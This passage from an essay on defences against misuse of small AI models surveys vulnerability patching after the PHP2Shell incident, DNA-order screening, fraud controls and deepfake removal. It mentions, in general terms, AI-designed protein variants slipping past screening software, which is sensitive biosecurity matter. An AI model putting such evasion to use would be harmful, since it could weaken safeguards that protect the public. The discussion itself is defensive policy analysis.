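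The delay comes mostly from human work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. Anthropic found that about 9% of the serious-looking findings its reviewers checked were false alarms, and some maintainers asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Claude also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among findings that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

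Companies that scan their own code can fix flaws much faster. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had paid staff and did not have to persuade outside volunteers to accept the fixes. The main shortage is therefore in shared software that nobody pays to maintain.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that in 2024 researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The bugs stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a security team called Calif used AI to help turn two flaws into a working attack, known as PHP2Shell. A fault that people had reasonably ignored when models were weaker had become an emergency. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was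 known two years ago*, blames long-standing technical debt, meaning repairs that a project keeps putting off.

Calif reported PHP2Shell privately to the PHP Foundation, and for months the two worked with the largest web hosts to install fixes before attackers learned the details. The foundation published the fixes on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days earlier, and mass activity began soon after the fixes came out.

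Most of those attempts seem to have failed. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful break-in by 22 October (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in an operation that hit targets in four countries. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also describes real but limited exploitation.

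Because the damage was limited, people have asked whether the alarm was excessive, including Irei (2026) in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, six weeks after the fixes. The response was also disruptive, as banks in Japan went offline as a precaution. Whittaker thinks private disclosure worked, but that defenders were also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both explanations fit the evidence, and we can't tell from one incident how much each contributed.

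Many servers will stay exposed for years. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists official fixes for PHP 8.2 and later but none for older versions. The day before the release, Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) counted 4.4 million PHP services on the internet. About 79% of those that revealed their version ran an unsupported one. Websites built with WordPress, a popular publishing program, do better. *WordPress PHP Versions 2026* (Greenough, 2026) found that 31% ran unsupported versions and another 22% ran PHP 8.2, which loses support on 31 December. In late 2022, closer to nine in ten ran unsupported versions.

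A fix can also be incomplete. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw, which reopened the route the October release had closed.

No public evidence links these attacks to a small model. But small models will probably become useful to attackers first in attacks of this kind, because exploiting a known flaw on an old server should take less skill than discovering a new one. Much of the defence against small models therefore consists of installing fixes that already exist.

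### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who got advice about a pathogen from a model would still need biological material. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check the customer's identity and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. An employee investigates any order that looks suspicious before the company makes the DNA. This check works even if the customer got advice from an offline model that never refuses.

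In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in 2025, Wittmann and colleagues tested whether AI could weaken this screening. Screening programs look for sequences similar to known threats, but AI design tools can propose a protein that might do the same job as a natural one despite having a noticeably different sequence. The researchers generated tens of thousands of variants of proteins of concern on a computer and ran them through several screening programs, which missed many of them.

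The study is a good example of adaptation. The researchers warned the screening companies, which updated their programs and fixed most of the weakness before the public knew about it. The updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unknown how many of the missed 3% would have been harmful. The design tools were open-source, and tools of this kind can often run on one graphics card.

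A more basic weakness is that some companies screen badly or not at all, and better software does not help if they don't use it. In a test approved by the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of a historical pandemic virus from 38 providers, and 36 sent them. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make short pieces of DNA, which shifts the job of screening from a few companies to many buyers.

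Governments have relied heavily on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders voluntarily. The US framework of April 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen, but it did not cover privately funded customers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and that deadline passed without a new version. The UK published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. Until every provider has to screen, a customer refused by one company can try another.

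### Slowing down payments

Fraud is the harm that small models are most clearly capable of assisting, and the bank transfer is an obvious place to stop it. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost in 2023 to business e-mail compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier. Banks can stop such a payment without knowing who or what wrote the e-mail. Anthropic says a Glasswing partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone broke into a customer's e-mail account and made fake phone calls.

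A call-back rule requires the person making a payment to confirm it through a number they already have, never one supplied in the message. This should defeat even a convincing clone of a manager's voice, because the call reaches the real manager. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. A separate call to one of the real colleagues would probably have exposed the fraud. Most of the evidence for call-backs comes from single cases like this one. Call-backs also fail when an employee skips them under pressure, which a good fraudster will try to create.

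Investigators can sometimes freeze the money after a fraud. In 2024, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop about $848 million in suspicious transfers and froze $562 million, or 66%. The rate for all frauds must be lower, because these victims had reported the fraud quickly enough for the team to act. Delaying a payment gives people more time to notice a fraud. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before, though this also inconveniences some honest customers.

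Since 7 October 2024, UK law has also required the bank that sends a fraudulent payment and the bank that receives it to share the cost of refunding most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. In the scheme's early months, victims recovered 85% to 90% of the money it covered, according to the payments regulator.

It is less clear whether liability prevents fraud. The trade body UK Finance reported that cases in which victims were tricked into sending money fell by 20% in 2024, while losses fell by only 2%. The refund rule applied for less than three months of that year, so it can hardly explain the fall. In the first half of 2025, cases fell again but losses rose by 12% from a year earlier. Banks may have stopped more small frauds while criminals concentrated on larger ones, but the totals aren't enough to show this.

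Staff training, one of Bernardi and colleagues' suggestions for phishing, had little effect in a large study. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues sent test e-mails to over 19,500 employees of a US hospital system for eight months. Trained staff had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained staff. By contrast, a 2019 Google study found that requiring people to approve each login on their phone blocked 99% of mass phishing attacks on accounts and 90% of targeted ones. Physical security keys blocked all of them. Login checks still work when the e-mail is perfectly written, which matters more as models improve, but they don't stop a message from persuading someone to pay a false invoice.

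### False news and fake nude images

Disinformation has no single step, like a bank transfer, where it can be stopped. Social media companies can remove accounts that behave suspiciously, as they did with accounts in the campaign against Takaichi, but readers have to judge the posts that stay up.

Short lessons help people somewhat to recognise false news and manipulation. Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people tips for spotting false news. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream headlines from false ones by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among highly educated Indians, but had no measurable effect in a rural Indian sample. The improvement faded over the following weeks. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques. The effect is small, but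 advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply.

The lessons may also make people doubt accurate news. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that several common approaches reduced belief in false claims but increased scepticism about true ones. These trials used headlines and familiar rhetorical tricks, so they provide little evidence on whether the lessons help against a calm, well-written message from a small model, which may contain nothing false.

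Sexual deepfakes harm the person depicted even if every viewer knows they are fake, so detection and media literacy do little to help that person. Removing a deepfake can at least limit how many people see it. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request.

Some evidence suggests that a legal duty makes a large difference to whether platforms remove reported images. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted and reported 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X. Within 25 hours, X had removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations. After more than three weeks, it had removed none of the 25 reported under its own rules on non-consensual nudity. Copyright law already gave X a strong reason to act quickly, and the new Act is meant to do the same for intimate images.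 The study was small, covered only one company and predates the Act.

Even when a platform follows the 48-hour rule, the image stays up long enough for people to copy it. The victim has to find and report each copy, and some sites will ignore the law. False requests could also lead platforms to remove lawful pictures, because a platform with two days to decide may find it safer to delete.

### Who has the money and the time

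Small organisations often can't afford these defences. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the PHP project has one full-time employee, even though much of the web depends on it. A village school or small hospital may have nobody who knows which version of PHP its website uses. Whittaker adds that PHP's bug reports are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same, and that large technology companies don't pay for their share of its use.

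Supporters of adaptation can reply that small organisations don't have to do most of the work. When a web host updates its servers, thousands of customers get the fix without doing anything. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists fund defences, and Anthropic is supporting an open-source security programme that helps maintainers sort bug reports. This is a good answer where a central company exists, but it doesn't help the owner of an old server that no one manages.

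Much of the burden of preventing fraud also falls on its victims. They are told to be suspicious of every call, but the hospital experiment suggests that such advice achieves little. Refund rules and removal duties shift some of the burden to banks and platforms, which can protect many people at once. Banks object that guaranteed refunds may make customers careless. The UK scheme partly addresses this by letting banks refuse refunds to customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable.

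### When attack is cheaper than defence

In software, better AI could eventually favour defenders. A developer can scan code before releasing it, with full access and a stronger model than most attackers have. If the scan finds everything a small model could find, that model has nothing new to exploit. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that leading systems could help defenders in this way, provided they find and fix flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. Glasswing has shown that these systems can find flaws fast enough, but fixes have not yet kept up, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

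Biology is less promising because, even when everything goes well, a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, far longer than a software update. Screening orders helps because it can stop attackers before they have the material, but almost all providers have to do it well, since a single missed order could be enough for an attack. Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even giving defenders a better model would not be enough. They want governments to respond early to such capabilities and be ready to slow their spread, if necessary by controlling access to computing power. Such controls could delay the training of a dangerous model, but would do little once a version that runs on a gaming card was public.
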